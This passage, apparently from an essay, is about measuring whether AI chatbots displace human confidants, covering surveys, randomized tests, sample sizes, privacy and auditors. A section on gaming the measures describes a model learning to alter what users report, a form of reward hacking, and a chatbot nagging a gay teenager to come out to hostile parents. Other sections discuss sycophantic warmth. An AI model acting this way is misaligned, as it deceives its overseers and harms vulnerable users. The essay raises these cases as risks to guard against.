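A company can't get most of these measures from its logs. If a woman tells Claude about a miscarriage and never mentions it again, the logs won't show whether she told anyone else. Some users report back ("I talked to my brother"), which gives a minimum for how many confided in someone else. But a chatbot that asks users whether they have will get more reports than one that doesn't, even if the same number did.

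Logs also end when the user leaves, even if it is only for another company's chatbot.

Conversation logs are better for studying what the AI does than what users do afterward. Anthropic used them to examine sycophancy in relationship guidance and found that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. A company could also count how often its model suggests talking to a particular person, but it would need other methods to find out whether users follow the suggestion.

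Surveys are the simplest of these methods. A company could invite a random sample of adult users to join a paid, month-long study. After some personal conversations with the AI, researchers would ask participants whom they would have told without it and whether they plan to tell anyone now. Two weeks later, participants would report whom they had told. The researchers would need to know which conversation each answer refers to, but not what the trouble was.

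People who agree to a study about confiding may differ from those who refuse. A man hiding his drinking from everyone will probably decline. Asking people whom they plan to tell can also change their answers, because the question may prompt them to tell somebody. Comparing randomly assigned groups solves this second problem if both groups get the same questions.

Developers can test whether a design choice has an effect by randomly assigning users to different versions. For example, they could give half of the participants a chatbot that offers to help them confide in a friend, and give the other half the usual version. Companies already run such tests to see which version people prefer, so they would mainly need to wait two weeks and ask a different question at the end.

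A feature test can't measure the effect of having an AI confidant versus having none, because every participant has one. Measuring that effect requires an experiment in which some people stop using AI, such as the trial in which Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks. Such experiments are expensive and hard to repeat every few months, but developers can use them to correct the surveys.

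Suppose one group of users keeps confiding in AI for a month while another agrees to stop (all the numbers here are invented). Users in the first group tell the AI about four troubles each, on average. They say they would otherwise have told a person about 1.2 of these, and that the AI led to 0.4 extra conversations with people. If they are right, the group that stopped should have 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 more human conversations per person than the first. If the difference is only 0.3, users are overestimating how many human conversations the AI replaces or underestimating how many it prompts. The company would then know not to take such answers at face value in its cheaper surveys.

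### How many people a test needs

The effects of AI on social life in existing trials are mostly 0.2 SD or less, so a useful test has to be large. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²*

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual rule that a test should give a false alarm no more than 5% of the time, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For an effect of 0.1 SD, *n* is about 1,570, or 3,140 people in total. Halving the effect quadruples the number, so an effect of 0.05 SD needs about 6,270 people in each group.

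Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect effects of 0.3 SD, but the effect on loneliness was 0.10. Measuring everyone several times gave them more precision than the simple formula assumes. Still, an estimate near the limit of what a study can detect is more likely to be too high than too low, which is a good reason to repeat the trial with more people. They screened 7,900 people to find 625 participants. At that rate, a trial with 3,140 participants would have to screen about 40,000.

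If only four in five people follow the instructions, an effect of 0.1 SD shrinks to about 0.08 SD on average, and the test needs 2,450 people in each group. Researchers can reduce the number of people needed by adjusting for how lonely each person was at the start. If everyone follows the instructions and the first and last scores have a correlation of 0.6, about 1,000 people in each group are enough.

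Estimating the effect on isolated users separately is harder. If one user in ten is isolated, a trial with 1,570 people per group contains only 157 isolated people in each, enough to detect an effect of about 0.32 SD. To detect an effect of 0.1 SD among them, the company would need 15,700 people per group or, at far lower cost, a sample that deliberately includes more isolated people.

To detect a fall in onward disclosure from 30% to 27%, a test needs about 3,550 people in each group who have confided something. If one person in ten answers the follow-up survey, that means inviting 35,500 per group. That many people would be very hard for a university to recruit, but they are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's weekly users.

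### When satisfaction rises and disclosure falls

A company that tests new versions of its chatbot only by asking users whether they like them could easily approve a version that makes users talk to other people less. Suppose the company compares its current chatbot with a warmer version that is quicker to take the user's side, and 10,000 users confide in each. All the figures here are invented.

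| | Current version | Warmer version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with their conversations | 78% | 84% |
| Still using it a month later | 60% | 66% |
| Troubles told to the AI, per user | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Share of these then told to a person | 30% | 24% |
| Troubles told to the AI and then to a person, per user | 1.20 | 1.08 |

The warmer version is a clear success on the first two rows, but its 10,000 users have 1,200 fewer conversations in which they tell a person what they told the AI. If the company never asks about those conversations, it will release the warmer version and consider the decision well supported by evidence.

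The example is plausible because people do like replies that may be bad for them. Anthropic found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval fell below the usual level when the conversations seemed to have led people to act against their own values or judgment. A rating given at the end of a chat comes too early to reflect regret about what the user does afterwards.

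The share in the fourth row could also fall harmlessly if people told the AI about more trivial troubles. If the warmer version led people to mention 5.5 troubles each, and they told another person about 24% of them, that would be 1.32 per user, more than with the current version. Companies should therefore count human conversations per person as well as the share of troubles passed on, and include troubles that people told a friend without telling the AI first.

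Even a real fall in human conversations doesn't prove harm, because some users may have solved the problem with the AI's help and no longer needed to talk about it. In the follow-up survey, developers should ask users whether the problem still bothers them and whether they wanted to talk to someone about it but didn't. If the warmer version's users tell fewer people and feel no better two weeks later, the case against that version is strong.

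### How a company could game the measures

People who must meet a target tend to find the easiest way to meet it. A company that wanted a lower reliance rate could train its model to change the subject whenever someone expresses affection. Users would learn not to say such things, and the rate would fall even if they were as dependent as before. The company could also make the chatbot so cold that distressed people move to another company's app, which would lower the rate too.

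A target for onward disclosure could make a chatbot nag users to confide in other people. It might urge a gay teenager to come out to parents who would throw him out, and the company would count the conversation as a success. Developers can partly guard against this by asking users whether they are glad they told someone, and by measuring how many stop confiding in anyone, human or AI, after the chatbot suggests talking to a person.

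Developers could also keep the outcome measures out of training. If a company rewards a model when users report that they called a friend, the model may learn to change what users report without making them more likely to call. It would be safer to train the model on examples of good replies, use the surveys only to check the result, and reword them from time to time.

Developers will still face commercial pressure. Platformer, a technology newsletter, points out that companies trying to reduce emotional dependence are also building products that users increasingly feel they can't live without. A team that sees fewer users return after a change will have to explain the drop to colleagues whose targets depend on return visits. So the person responsible for growth shouldn't also decide how to respond to the substitution results.

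### Privacy and outside auditors

To see whether someone is becoming more isolated, a company has to keep information about their distress over weeks or months. OpenAI already looks for warning signs across conversations, but for now only those that suggest a risk of self-harm or harm to others. Extending this to loneliness or marital trouble would create a record that many users would not want to see in a divorce court, and people who knew about it might confide less.

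A company doesn't have to monitor hundreds of millions of people to learn whether a feature reduces human contact, because a test with 3,140 volunteers can detect a small average effect. Warning an individual user does require information about that person. For research, an outside team could keep the volunteers' answers and receive only a code showing which version each person had. The team should delete the link between answers and accounts when the study ends.

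Consent needs particular care with teenagers, because a girl may need permission to join a study from a parent she discusses with the chatbot. Researchers could recruit through schools and ask an ethics board to approve other safeguards, but they shouldn't leave teenagers out, because results for adults may not apply to them.

Companies have started to give outsiders some access to usage data. In 2026 Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, run analyses they had designed on Claude data. Stanford and Oxford each covered about 250,000 ordinary chats, while METR studied coding sessions. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the plans first. This is a real improvement on a company studying its own data, but the teams were still studying logs, which don't show whom people talked to afterwards.

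An outside team auditing whether a chatbot replaces human confidants should write the survey, see how the company assigned people to groups, and publish its plan before the results come in. It should be free to publish whatever it finds. University researchers have the skills, but a company can end their access at any time, so in the long run a public health agency or regulator would be better placed to insist on access. The auditor should also ask users of several products the same questions, because people often use more than one chatbot. Otherwise, a company that loses its most isolated users to a competitor will seem to have helped them.

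### What result should lead to a change

A company should decide how it will respond to the results before seeing them, because almost any small effect can look acceptable afterwards. It could reasonably commit to withdrawing or redesigning a feature if the feature clearly reduces the number of human conversations and users are no better off at the follow-up. "Clearly" could mean that the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in conversations lies below zero.

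The rule also has to cover unclear results. A test with 500 people in each group has a margin of error of about 0.12 SD. Even if it finds no difference, the feature could still be reducing contact by that much, which is more than the effect on loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found. With 1,570 people in each group, the margin is 0.07 SD. A company could promise not to release a feature to everyone until it has ruled out a loss of contact of more than 0.1 SD, both on average and among isolated people. A small, imprecise study would then delay a release instead of helping to justify it, as it does under the usual practice.

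If heavy users with suicidal thoughts, for example, are leaving therapy more often in one group than in the other, the researchers should stop the test without waiting for 3,140 people to finish. They would need an independent monitoring board to review the data during the test, like those used in large medical trials.

If the AI reduces human contact, the company could withdraw the feature responsible or offer more help in reaching a friend, then repeat the test, all without stopping people from confiding in the AI. If the AI mainly reduces contact for people who could easily have talked to someone, but helps people who have nobody else, a general restriction would hurt the second group. The company would do better to change how the AI responds when a user mentions a sister or a therapist they have stopped talking to.
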